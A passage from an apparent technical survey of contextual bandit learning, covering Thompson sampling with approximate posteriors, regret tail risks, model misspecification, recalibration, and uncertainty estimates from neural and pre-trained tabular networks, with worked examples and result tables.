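*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) studies how regret changes when Thompson sampling draws from an approximation to the posterior. Its first example has two actions whose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The better action has a mean of 0.6 and the other has a mean of 0.5. The learner's prior ranks them in the wrong order, with a mean of 0.1 for the better action and 0.9 for the other, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each.

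In one experiment, multiplying the posterior's standard deviations by either 4.5 or 0.3 raised the average regret above that of exact Thompson sampling. Each version ran 1,000 times, for 100 rounds each time.

The narrowed learner mostly chose the worse action. In the first round, exact Thompson sampling picks the better action 13 per cent of the time, and the narrowed version does so about once in 12,000 runs. Once the learner has learned that the other action is worth about 0.5, these chances rise to 21 per cent and 0.4 per cent per round. By a rough calculation, six narrowed runs in ten never try the better action.

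The widened learner easily finds the better action but keeps picking the worse one. After 50 tries of each, exact Thompson sampling would pick the worse action less than 1 per cent of the time, while the widened version would still pick it about 29 per cent of the time.

To find out whether the distortion spoiled the data or only the choices, Phan and colleagues swapped the data between learners. The distorted learner chose actions using a posterior built from data that exact Thompson sampling had gathered, and, in a separate test, exact Thompson sampling chose actions using the distorted learner's data. The results were those expected from the asymmetry argument. The widened learner did no better with the exact learner's data, and exact sampling did as well with the widened learner's data as with its own. The narrowed learner improved a great deal with the exact learner's data, and exact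 sampling did almost as badly as the narrowed learner when it used the narrowed learner's data.

The misleading prior may have decided this result. With the prior means reversed, the narrowed learner would have chosen the better action from the start and beaten exact Thompson sampling. A larger experiment avoids this problem by drawing the true means from the learner's own prior. It had 50 actions with correlated means, ran for 3,000 rounds, and tested two approximations that people use in practice. Ensemble sampling keeps a few separately trained models, five in this case, and acts on one at random each round. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution that has no correlations, which makes the approximation too narrow. If two means each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the approximation gives each a standard deviation of 0.44.

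Both methods behaved like the narrowed learner. Their regret fell significantly when they used the exact learner's data. It also fell when Phan and colleagues forced them to choose at random with probability $50/t$ in round $t$, or in about 255 of the 3,000 rounds. In the example with two actions, forced exploration helped the narrowed learner but not the widened one.

### What a small error still allows

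It would be convenient if a good enough approximation guaranteed low regret. Phan and colleagues prove that it doesn't if "good enough" means a small constant value of the usual error measures. They measure error with the α-divergence between the true posterior $\Pi$ and the approximation $Q$, whose densities are $\pi$ and $q$:

$$D_\alpha(\Pi,Q)=\frac{1-\int \pi(m)^{\alpha}\,q(m)^{1-\alpha}\,dm}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

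As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the $\alpha$-divergence between the posterior $\Pi$ and its approximation $Q$ becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(\Pi,Q)$, which is large if $Q$ gives very little probability to outcomes that are plausible under $\Pi$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes $D(Q,\Pi)$, which is large if $Q$ gives substantial probability to outcomes that have almost none under $\Pi$. Variational inference usually minimises $D(Q,\Pi)$, so its approximation tends to cover one part of the posterior well and miss the rest.

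For any $\alpha$ above 0, an approximation can explore too much forever, however small the permitted error. The proof divides the density by a constant $r$ slightly above 1 wherever the better action is ahead, and moves the missing probability to where the worse action is ahead. With $\alpha=1$, the error is at most $\ln r$, and the learner picks the worse action with probability at least $1-1/r$ in every round. An error of 0.01 thus allows the learner to choose wrongly in about 1 per cent of rounds forever. If the gap between the actions is 0.1, the regret is about 10 units over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million. This regret is linear, but it is no worse than that of epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.02$, and many applications could tolerate it.

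For any $\alpha$ below 1, an approximation can explore too little. The proof constructs one by removing from the posterior every possibility in which the better action is ahead, so the learner never tries that action. If the true posterior gives those possibilities a total probability of 1 per cent, the error $D(Q,\Pi)$ is $-\ln 0.99$, which is again about 0.01. The learner now loses the whole gap in every round, or 1,000 units over 10,000 rounds. The construction needs a prior under which trying the worse action gives no information about which action is better. This can arise in practice. For example, an app that always prompts its users to walk learns how often they walk after a prompt, but not whether they would have walked anyway.

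The two losses are more similar when averaged over the prior. The neglected action is better in only 1 per cent of worlds, so if the gap is 0.1 in those worlds, the Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds is about 10 units in the second case as well.

Forced exploration fixes only some of these failures. Phan and colleagues prove that for $\alpha\le 0$, regret becomes sublinear, even when the error is large, if the learner also chooses at random with a probability that shrinks to zero slowly enough. A probability of $1/t$ is enough, or about ten random rounds in the first 10,000. With these random rounds, the true posterior eventually concentrates on the best action. The approximation must then concentrate there too, because $D(Q,\Pi)$ would otherwise grow without limit. For $\alpha>0$, forced exploration does not help, because the true posterior is already right and the approximation still departs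 from it.

The guarantee is weak in practice because the approximation's probability of picking the worse action can fall much more slowly than the true posterior probability that this action is better. Suppose $D(Q,\Pi)$ is 1.5, as it was for the narrowed learner. If the true posterior probability is one in a million, the bound still allows the approximation to pick the worse action 14 per cent of the time. At one in a trillion, the bound allows 6 per cent.

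Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error*, replied that the trouble comes from bounding the error in only one direction. They bound two α-divergences, one with $\alpha$ above 1 and one with $\alpha$ below 0. Together, the bounds exclude approximations that assign zero probability where the posterior does not, or that keep a fixed probability where the posterior probability has fallen almost to zero. For actions with rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that regret can then grow logarithmically, even if the constant that bounds the error is large.

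The learner computes an upper quantile of the approximate posterior for each action and picks the action with the highest one. A two-sided limit on divergence bounds the error in these quantiles. If the divergences at $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=-1$ are at most 1.5, a value that is exceeded with probability $s$ under the approximation has a true probability of being exceeded between $s^2/4$ and $2\sqrt s$. If $s$ is one in 10,000, the true probability lies between one in 400 million and 2 per cent. The learner can compensate for this enormous range by using a more extreme quantile, setting $s=1/(4t^2)$ to keep the true probability at most $1/t$. This widens the confidence interval only moderately, because its width typically depends on the logarithm of $s$.

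The learner's designer therefore has to know roughly how bad the approximation is. If a normal posterior's standard deviation is 0.3 times what it should be, an upper limit with a true 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low has a chance of only about $3.5\times10^{-25}$ under that posterior. Nobody would choose such an extreme quantile without already suspecting the error. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) extends the result to contexts and linear rewards. If both divergences are bounded, linear Thompson sampling keeps its regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, and bounding only one of them is again not enough.

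### Rare runs with very large losses

Even a learner with exact uncertainty estimates has some runs in which it misjudges the best action. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied how often this happens to learners that achieve the lowest possible average regret, the Lai–Robbins bound. These include Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of the upper-confidence-bound rule with limits fitted to the reward distribution. For normal and many other continuous rewards, they prove that

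$$P\big(R(T)>x\big)\approx\frac1x$$

for $x$ from any small power of $T$ up to a fraction of $T$. The symbol means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that approaches 1. No learner with logarithmic average regret could have a much heavier tail, because large losses would then raise the average.

With such a tail, losses between 1,000 and 10,000 units contribute about as much to the average as losses between 10 and 100. The average squared regret grows at least roughly in proportion to $T$. Ignoring constants, regret after a million rounds would average about 14, with a standard deviation of about 1,000.

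Large losses almost always occur because the best action does badly in its first few tries and the learner then neglects it. Fan and Glynn show that in runs with large regret, the averages of the inferior actions are still accurate, so the learner hasn't overrated them. Underrating the best action can cause a loss proportional to $T$ after only about $\ln T$ unusually poor rewards, and the probability of that falls like a power of $T$. Overrating an inferior action causes as large a loss only if the number of unusually good rewards is proportional to $T$, because the learner keeps testing the action it overrates. The probability of that falls exponentially in $T$. For example, an action that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has three or fewer successes in ten tries about once in 18 runs, while an action that succeeds 40 per cent of the time reaches 500 successes in 1,000 tries about once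 in ten billion runs.

Rewards of 0 or 1 give a somewhat lighter tail. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formula for KL-UCB gives a tail of about $x^{-1.32}$. The exponent approaches −1 as the two rates get closer.

The asymmetry gets much worse if the learner underestimates the noise. For two actions with normal rewards, KL-UCB and Gaussian Thompson sampling both have a tail of $x^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the variance the learner assumes divided by the true variance. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the expected number of times the learner tries the worse action grows at least about as fast as $T^{1-\kappa}$. The last column of the table gives this growth rate at a million rounds, ignoring all constants.

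| True standard deviation ÷ assumed | $\kappa$ | Growth of tries of the worse action | At a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | $\ln T$ | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | $\ln T$ | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | $T^{0.17}$ | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | $T^{0.56}$ | 2,200 |
| 2 | 0.25 | $T^{0.75}$ | 32,000 |
| 3.3 | 0.09 | $T^{0.91}$ | 290,000 |

As Fan and Glynn emphasise, even the slightest misspecification rules out logarithmic regret in the long run. At a million rounds, however, the table suggests that a 10 per cent error in the standard deviation matters little, while a 50 per cent error matters a great deal.

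The last row is the narrowed learner from the earlier experiment. Multiplying every posterior standard deviation by 0.3 gives exactly the posterior of a learner that assumes 0.3 times the true noise and 0.3 times the original prior width, so the narrowed learner's regret grows almost linearly. For the widened learner, $\kappa$ is about 20. It tries the worse action about 20 times as often as necessary in the long run, but its regret is still logarithmic and a catastrophic run is extremely unlikely. The over-exploration theorem describes the worst approximation within a given error limit, and simple widening is far from the worst.

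Ignoring dependence between successive rewards has the same effect as underestimating noise. If a user's good and bad days come in streaks, with a correlation of 0.2 between successive rewards, the variance of a long-run average is 1.5 times what it would be if the rewards were independent. A learner that assumes independence would then have a $\kappa$ of about 0.67, even if its estimate of a single reward's variance were exactly right.

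Fan and Glynn show that multiplying the amount of exploration by $1+b$ changes the tail of the loss distribution from about $1/x$ to about $1/x^{1+b}$, and that no learner can get the lighter tail with less exploration. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the lowest possible long-run loss corresponded to about 46 units over 10,000 rounds. Doubling the exploration would add another 46 units to that loss and, with continuous rewards, reduce the chance of a loss on the order of 10,000 units from roughly one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

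UCB1 gives even more protection than that. Its bonus is sized for normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, but rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5, UCB1 would be in the first row of the table, and UCB1 with half the bonus would be in the second.

If a learner's probability of a loss proportional to $T$ falls faster than $T^{-b}$ for every $b$, it can't have logarithmic regret, because the required exploration grows without limit as $b$ increases. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu published designs in 2022 that give up logarithmic regret to make such losses this rare. The learners' average regret is of order $\sqrt T$ in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, and their probability of a loss proportional to $T$ falls exponentially in $\sqrt T$.

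### When the model has the wrong shape

So far the learner's model could represent the true mean rewards, and only its uncertainty was wrong. When the model cannot represent them, more data can make the learner perform worse. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example with one feature $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Action 1 has a mean reward of 0 when $x$ is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. Action 2 always has a mean reward of 0.5. The learner wrongly assumes that the mean rewards are linear in $x$.

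This mistake would be harmless with data from all contexts. The straight line that best fits action 1 is $1.5x-0.25$, which crosses 0.5 exactly at $x=0.5$, so the learner chooses correctly everywhere. But it then takes action 1 only when $x$ is above 0.5, where the mean reward is always 1. A line fitted to these data is flat at 1, so the learner chooses action 1 in every context and loses 0.5 per round whenever $x$ is below 0.5. Those mistakes supply data from all contexts, the next fitted line again leads to correct choices, and the cycle repeats.

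Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed this cycle in 50 simulations of FALCON+, an algorithm that refits its model on data from the latest stretch of rounds and favours actions with high estimated rewards. The average regret per round fell at first and then rose again. They blame the learner's uncertainty estimates, which ignore the possibility that the model is wrong and are therefore far too small where the learner extrapolates. They add that LinUCB can settle on an inferior policy in the same example.

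Their algorithm tests for an unexpected drop in rewards and, if it finds one, returns to an earlier policy that performed well. It doesn't need to estimate how wrong the model is. With $K$ actions and a typical model error of $\epsilon$, misspecification adds regret of order $\epsilon\sqrt K\,T$, and they show that methods of this type can't do better in general. In the example $\epsilon$ is 0.25, so the bound allows regret of about 0.35 per round, ignoring constants. Always taking the same action would lose only 0.25 per round, so the guarantee is useful only for much more accurate models.

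### What recalibration gains

Recalibration is a more direct way to fix wrong uncertainty estimates. It compares a model's past forecasts with the outcomes and learns a correction. If only 60 per cent of outcomes fell below the stated 80 per cent quantiles, the corrected forecast treats a stated 80 per cent quantile as a 60 per cent quantile. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) applied recalibration to LinUCB in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on two synthetic problems, one of which they describe as exactly linear, and on four real datasets, with 2,000 examples and ten trials each. The table shows the average total reward.

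| Dataset | LinUCB | Recalibrated LinUCB | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,209.8 ± 12.1 | 1,210.3 ± 12.1 | 1,231.8 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176.3 ± 11.9 | 1,174.6 ± 12.0 | 1,202.3 |
| Mushroom | 1,429.4 ± 154.0 | 1,676.1 ± 164.1 | 3,122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 ± 3.5 | 677.8 ± 5.0 | 1,200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 ± 1.2 | 198.9 ± 4.7 | 1,200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 ± 1.7 | 603.7 ± 3.8 | 1,200.0 |

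Recalibration made no difference on the synthetic data, where the linear model was adequate. It clearly helped on Covertype, Adult and Census, and nearly tripled the reward on Census. Reward also rose on Mushroom, but the error ranges overlap, so that gain may be due to chance. Even with recalibration, the learner got only half of the possible reward on Census and a sixth on Adult. Malik and colleagues conclude that linear models are not expressive enough for these datasets, a problem that correcting the uncertainty cannot fix.

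Recalibration can do little to fix the model because it may only change how much the learner explores. LinUCB's score is a quantile of a normal forecast. With $\alpha=1$ it is the 84 per cent quantile, one standard deviation above the estimate. Suppose that 84 per cent of past rewards fell below the point two standard deviations above the estimate. The recalibrated learner then uses two standard deviations instead of one. If the same correction applies to every action, this is LinUCB with $\alpha=2$, and the estimates and the relative widths of the intervals stay the same. Li and colleagues had tuned $\alpha$ on clicks in the Yahoo experiment, and recalibration may largely automate that tuning. The comparison doesn't include LinUCB with a larger $\alpha$, so it can't show how much of the gain would have come from simply exploring more.

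Malik and colleagues also looked at rounds in which the recalibrated learner chose the best action and the ordinary one didn't. In these rounds, the ordinary learner underestimated the best action and overestimated the one it chose. This fits the asymmetry argument but is weak evidence for it, because they selected rounds in which the ordinary learner was wrong, where we would expect its estimates to err in this direction whatever the cause.

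Recalibration can help even without exploration. In the same paper, a program ordered perishable goods for a simulated shop, using real sales records from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. Recalibrating its demand forecasts reduced wasted and missing stock from 20,506 units to 16,793. The program's orders did not affect the sales records, so the improvement came entirely from better planning.

A bandit learner's data also change as it learns, so a correction learned from old forecasts may not suit new ones. *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) presents a method that updates the correction after every outcome and makes no assumption about where the data come from. It divides the probabilities from 0 to 1 into narrow bands and runs a separate correction for each. Even if an opponent chose the outcomes, the forecasts would become calibrated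 in the long run, to within a chosen tolerance, with almost no loss of accuracy relative to the original model. On a dataset of Facebook comment counts, the calibration error fell from 0.251 to 0.052.

Deshpande and colleagues tried the method in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to an expensive function by evaluating one input at a time. This resembles a bandit with very many related actions, because the model's uncertainty determines which input to evaluate next. They report that recalibration made the search converge faster, often to better solutions.

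The theoretical guarantee takes effect slowly. With a tolerance of 0.05, the remaining error shrinks to that size only after about 160,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee also covers only the outcomes that the learner observes, so if an overconfident model rules out part of the search space, its forecasts there can stay wrong.

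## Uncertainty estimates from neural networks and language models

Linear models have a formula for their uncertainty, but they predict poorly when rewards depend on the context in complicated ways. Neural networks often predict better, but training finds only one setting of the network's parameters that fits the past rewards, so it produces a reward estimate and no posterior. Many other settings would fit about as well but give different forecasts where data are scarce, and a posterior would have to cover them all.

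Suppose the health app's network forecasts a 30 per cent chance that a user will walk after a new message. The network can output 0.3 after the app has tried the message three times or 3,000 times, so the forecast alone doesn't show whether the message needs more testing. In principle, Bayes' rule applies to a network's parameters, but even a small network has thousands of them, and their posterior has no convenient formula. Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior or use a substitute that takes less computation.

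### Confidence bounds from a network's features

The last hidden layer of a network turns a context and action $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and the forecast is a weighted sum of these numbers. Bayesian regression on the last layer treats $\phi(x)$ as the feature vector of a linear model:

1. The learner computes $\phi(x)$ for every available action.
2. It scores the actions with LinUCB's formula, using $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$, or with a draw from the posterior of linear Thompson sampling.
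3. It takes the action with the highest score and updates the last layer's weights and the matrix $V$.
4. At regular intervals, it retrains the whole network on all the data so far.

*Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Bui, Mallada and Liu, 2025) builds on the optimistic version, called Neural-LinUCB. The extra computation is small, because $V$ has only 10,000 entries if the last layer has 100 units. But $V$ describes uncertainty only about the last layer's weights, not about the features. If the network has learned to give weekdays and weekends the same features, weekday data will shrink the bonus for weekends too, even if the app has never sent a prompt on a weekend.

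Retraining also causes a problem in Neural-LinUCB, which builds $V$ from feature vectors produced by successive versions of the network. The same position in the vector may represent something different after each retraining. Recomputing the old features would fix this but would require another pass through the whole history.

NeuralUCB, which Zhou, Li and Gu published in 2020, takes account of every layer. It uses the gradient $g(x)$, which records how much the forecast $f(x)$ would change if each parameter changed slightly. In a linear model the gradient is just the feature vector, so the method generalises LinUCB. With $m$ units per layer, the score is

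$$f(x)+\gamma\sqrt{\frac{g(x)^\top Z^{-1}g(x)}{m}},\qquad Z=\lambda I+\frac1m\sum_{s<t}g(x_s)g(x_s)^\top,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the amount of exploration. NeuralTS, from 2021, draws each action's score from a normal distribution centred on $f(x)$, with a standard deviation proportional to the same square root.

The matrix $Z$ has a row and a column for every parameter. In *Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models*, Gupta, Tavker and colleagues (2026) ran neural baselines with a single hidden layer of 100 units. On a dataset of spoken letters, the input had 1,872 entries, so the network had about 187,000 parameters and a full $Z$ would have 35 billion entries. Implementations usually keep only the diagonal, which ignores how the parameters depend on each other.

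Both neural methods have regret bounds of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, but the proofs require extremely wide networks. According to Bui and colleagues, the bound for Neural-LinUCB needs a width of at least $T^3$. For 10,000 rounds, that means at least a trillion units per layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to any practical network.

### Ensembles and random inputs

Ensemble sampling trains several models and acts on one chosen at random each round. Disagreement among the models represents uncertainty. The method approximates Thompson sampling if the models agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. Bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different random sample of the data, helps produce this disagreement. Gupta and colleagues used a baseline ensemble of ten networks, in which each observation had an 80 per cent chance of entering each network's training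 set.

Training ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as training one, and ten is still a small sample. If an action has a 5 per cent chance of being the best, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of ten independent posterior draws would rank it first. The learner would then not choose the action until retraining changed some of the forecasts.

Resampling also fails when an action's results are all the same. If action B fails on its only try, its average is 0 in every sample that includes it. *Garbage In, Reward Out* proved that plain bootstrapping can have linear regret for this reason. The problem fades once an action has mixed results. After three successes in ten tries, a bootstrapped average is above one half about 5 per cent of the time and exactly one half another 10 per cent. The posterior with a uniform prior gave an 11 per cent chance that the success rate is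 above one half.

The learner therefore needs some disagreement that doesn't come from the data. An epistemic neural network takes a random index $z$ as an extra input, and its forecast $f(x,z)$ varies with $z$ where more data could change the answer. An ensemble is a special case in which $z$ is the number of a network. The epinet, which *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* tests against ensembles, is a small network that adds this variation to an ordinary one:

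$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma^L\big(\phi(x),z\big)+\sigma^P(x,z).$$

Here $\mu$ is the ordinary network, $\sigma^L$ is trainable and $\sigma^P$ stays fixed at random values. Before training, $\sigma^P$ gives a different forecast for each $z$. Training minimises the average error over many values of $z$, so $\sigma^L$ learns to cancel these differences for contexts that the data cover. A penalty on large parameters stops it from cancelling them completely after only a few observations. Where there are no data, the differences tend to remain. To act, the learner draws one $z$ and takes the action with the highest forecast for that $z$.

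The epinet in these experiments had two hidden layers of 15 units and an index of eight numbers. It matched the joint forecasts of large ensembles and outperformed them in the bandit, using orders of magnitude less computation. This supports the claim that a large ensemble isn't necessary. But the fixed part $\sigma^P$ came from the same distribution as the networks that generated the simulated problems, so the epinet started with the right prior, an advantage that a health app's designers wouldn't have.

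### Why supervised accuracy was a poor guide

By 2018 researchers had many approximate posteriors for neural networks, most of them developed for supervised learning. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek compared them in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* by running Thompson sampling with each one. The methods included variational inference, bootstrapped ensembles and dropout, which switches off random units to make the network's forecasts vary. Many methods that had done well in supervised learning did poorly in bandits, while Bayesian regression on the last layer was among the most reliable.

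Riquelme and colleagues identified slowly converging uncertainty estimates as a problem. In supervised learning, a model can train on a fixed dataset for as long as it needs before anyone uses its predictions. A bandit learner needs usable uncertainty estimates after a handful of rewards, and its early mistakes affect what data it collects next. Regression on the last layer uses an exact formula to update the uncertainty after every reward, even if the features are out of date.

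The comparison helped establish a standard benchmark that turns classification datasets into bandits. Each class becomes an action, and the learner gets a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. These problems are easy to create and varied, but their rewards contain almost no noise because choosing the same action for the same example always gives the same reward, so they hardly test whether a method can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

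### Adjusting for noise

A noisy reward should reduce the learner's uncertainty less than a precise one. The method of Bui and colleagues, Neural-σ²-LinUCB, adds this to regression on the last layer. For a reward between $a$ and $b$ with forecast $\hat r$, it estimates an upper limit on the variance of the noise:

$$\hat\sigma^2=(b-\hat r)(\hat r-a).$$

For clicks, with $a=0$ and $b=1$, this is $\hat r(1-\hat r)$, the exact variance if the forecast is right. The regression weights each observation by the inverse of this variance, with a floor on the variance so that no single observation dominates. An observation with a predicted click rate of 5 per cent has a variance of 0.0475, compared with 0.25 at 50 per cent, so it counts about five times as much.

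When the true variance limits $\sigma_t^2$ are known, the regret bound improves from order $Rd\sqrt T$ to

$$R\sqrt{dT}+d\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma_t^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $R$ is the largest possible size of the noise and $d$ is the number of features. With 100 features and click rates of 1 per cent, the new bound is about a fifth of the old one, ignoring constants. If the method has to estimate the variances, an extra term for the estimation error appears under the second square root.

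Bui and colleagues report better calibration and lower regret than earlier neural methods on synthetic data and several standard datasets, including two of images. They present the method as a less demanding alternative to recalibration, which needs held-out data in every round. However, errors in the forecast carry over to the uncertainty estimate. If an action succeeds 30 per cent of the time but the forecast is 2 per cent, the estimated variance is 0.02 when it should be 0.21. Each observation of that action then gets about ten times the weight it should, so the learner is most overconfident about actions it already underrates.

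They also propose a training loss that compares the squared error of each reward forecast with $\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi$, the variance of the estimated mean. That variance should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but the average squared error can't fall below the noise variance. The loss therefore pushes the interval for the mean towards the width of an interval for a single reward. This does little harm on nearly noiseless classification data, but it could cause needless exploration in a health app, where the same prompt has different results from day to day.

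### Networks trained in advance on simulated data

All of these methods train a network from scratch on bandit data, so they have the least information at the start, when exploration matters most. Prior-data fitted networks do most of their learning before they see any bandit data. For each of a huge number of training tables, a program draws a random data-generating process from a broad prior, simulates the table from it, and has the network forecast a missing outcome from the other rows. Training optimizes the average log score, which is best when the forecasts equal the Bayesian predictive distribution under that prior, so the network learns to approximate that distribution. Given a new table, it produces a forecast in a single pass, without changing its parameters. TabPFN and TabICL are two such networks.

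The forecast is a distribution for the next reward, but Thompson sampling needs one for the mean reward. *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) derives the distribution for the mean from how the network's forecasts have changed as data arrived. If the network were an exact Bayesian forecaster, its forecast of the mean would eventually settle on the true mean, so the remaining distance would be its epistemic error. Past movements indicate how large that distance is likely to be. For a plain running average, the $i$th observation moves the forecast by about $1/i$ times the noise. After $n$ observations, the squares of all later movements sum to about the noise variance divided by $n$, which is the usual squared standard error.

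Feeding the network every initial stretch of a 10,000-row history would take 10,000 passes. PFN-TS uses only the first 2, 4, 8, 16 rows and so on, or 13 stretches in all. Let $m_t$ be the forecast for the current context from the first $t$ rows, and $D_j$ the change between neighbouring sizes $t_{j-1}$ and $t_j$. The estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{t_jt_{j-1}}{t_j-t_{j-1}}\,D_j^2,$$

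and the learner draws the mean reward from a normal distribution with mean $m_{t_J}$ and variance $\hat V/t_J$.

Suppose the forecasts for a prompt after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 rows are 0.50, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.47. The changes are 0.20, −0.15, −0.10, 0.07 and −0.05, with weights 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. This gives $\hat V\approx0.16$, so the draw has a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.16/64}=0.05$. A plain average over 64 tries would have a standard error of 0.06.

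To save time, PFN-TS stores the network's internal calculations at each of these sizes and makes its decisions from the latest stored set. Just before a history reaches 128 rows, it is therefore still using only the first 64. PFN-TS can keep a separate table for each action or one shared table with a column for the action. It runs both versions for a while and keeps the one whose forecasts better fit the observed rewards. The shared table lets data from one action inform predictions for the others, but PFN-TS still draws the actions' means independently, which Tan and colleagues describe as a heuristic.

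They prove a regret bound for the version with separate tables. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest possible difference in round $t$ between the action probabilities of PFN-TS and those of exact Thompson sampling under the same prior. The extra regret is at most

$$2B\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $2B$ limits the expected gap between actions. The factor $T-t+1$ appears because one different action can change all the data that follow. If every $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.001 and $2B=1$, the bound allows about 50,000 units of extra regret over 10,000 rounds, five times the largest possible loss. The theorem identifies the quantity that matters, but the case for PFN-TS has to rest on experiments.

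Another approach generates the missing outcomes instead of estimating a variance. Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Cai and colleagues that starts with a sequence model trained on earlier bandit tasks. In each round, the model fills in an outcome for every action the learner didn't take, and the learner fits a policy to the completed table and follows it. The learner explores because different random completions lead to different policies. Gupta and colleagues note that this works even for an action nobody has tried. But the method needs data from similar earlier tasks and a full round of generation for each decision, while PFN-TS needs neither.

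### How the pre-trained networks performed

Tan and colleagues compared PFN-TS with six other learners over 10,000 rounds, running each five times. The table shows regret on three of their eight synthetic problems. The Friedman function is a standard nonlinear test, and BFTS is Thompson sampling with a Bayesian model that sums the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Learner | Friedman | Linear | Rewards from BFTS's own prior |
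|---|---|---|---|
| PFN-TS | 233 ± 94 | 261 ± 82 | 51 ± 31 |
| BFTS | 680 ± 99 | 570 ± 213 | 51 ± 20 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 15,691 ± 12,812 | 67 ± 14 | 301 ± 76 |
| NeuralTS | 5,697 ± 10,350 | 521 ± 235 | 198 ± 73 |

Linear Thompson sampling did best on linear rewards but failed badly on the Friedman function. PFN-TS stayed close to a learner with the right model built in on every problem except the linear one, where it lost about four times as much as the linear method. The very wide error ranges for NeuralTS and linear Thompson sampling suggest that some runs got stuck while others did well.

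The uncertainty estimates were also checked directly, on regression data that no bandit had selected. On Friedman data, the nominal 95 per cent intervals for the mean had close to 95 per cent coverage and were much shorter than the tree model's. On linear data, their coverage was too low.

On classification data, PFN-TS had the lowest regret on six of eight datasets. It clearly failed on Shuttle, which has seven actions and very uneven classes, losing 681 ± 572 units compared with 108 for BFTS. Tan and colleagues note that most actions there earn no reward for many rounds. This causes a problem similar to the bootstrap's. If an action has produced only zeros, the forecasts hardly move, $\hat V$ is close to zero, and PFN-TS treats the action as almost certainly worthless. Short histories are a problem even when some rewards are nonzero, because an average of five squared changes is a rough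 estimate of a variance. The researchers suggest setting a minimum variance or borrowing information from other actions.

PFN-TS showed a similar early weakness in a test on real records. The Drink Less trial used a phone app for people at risk of hazardous drinking. Each day for 30 days, the app randomly sent each of 349 participants a standard message, a tailored message or none. The reward was 1 if the participant opened the app within the next hour. Tan and colleagues replayed these 10,470 decisions and estimated how well each learner's choices would have done. PFN-TS had the highest estimated value by the end but was behind BFTS over shorter periods.

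Gupta and colleagues use the same kind of network with a much simpler source of randomness. Each round, their method, BC-ICL, randomly samples rows from the history with replacement, gives them to the network and takes the action with the highest forecast. All actions share one table, so resampled rows for one action can also shift the forecasts for others, which helps avoid the problem of an action with only failures. On Shuttle, BC-ICL with TabICL lost 92 units, which is only roughly comparable with the 681 from Tan and colleagues because the setups differ.

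BC-ICL outperformed the neural baselines by a wide margin. On the Mushroom dataset, for example, it lost 38 units, compared with 130 for a bootstrapped ensemble and 252 for NeuralTS. But this doesn't show that its exploration was better, because it also had a better predictor. The next table gives average regret over ten runs for three ways of using the same TabPFN network. "Sampling" means choosing each action with the probability the network assigns to it.

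| Dataset | Greedy | Sampling | BC-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 2,887 | 2,761 | 2,752 |
| Isolet | 3,777 | 3,589 | 3,575 |
| Letter | 4,481 | 4,342 | 4,074 |
| MNIST | 1,793 | 1,654 | 1,453 |
| Mushroom | 36 | 40 | 39 |
| Shuttle | 88 | 94 | 106 |

On Isolet, the greedy version outperformed NeuralTS, which lost 4,387 units, so three quarters of BC-ICL's advantage over NeuralTS came from the predictor. MNIST provides the strongest evidence for exploration, because the greedy version did worse than NeuralUCB, at 1,656, and bootstrapping cut its regret by 19 per cent. On Covertype and Isolet, the difference between sampling and BC-ICL is under 1 per cent, far smaller than the variation between runs, although Gupta and colleagues say that sampling significantly underperforms BC-ICL. The way they described actions to the network mattered more. Adding features that combine the context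 with the action cut final regret on Isolet by 30 to 40 per cent.

Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that sampling from the forecast for the next reward performed much worse than sampling from the estimate for the mean reward. Noise in the rewards may explain the difference. When rewards have almost no noise, the forecast's remaining uncertainty is nearly all epistemic, so the two kinds of sampling behave similarly. When rewards are noisy, a learner that samples single rewards keeps exploring long after its estimates of the means are accurate.

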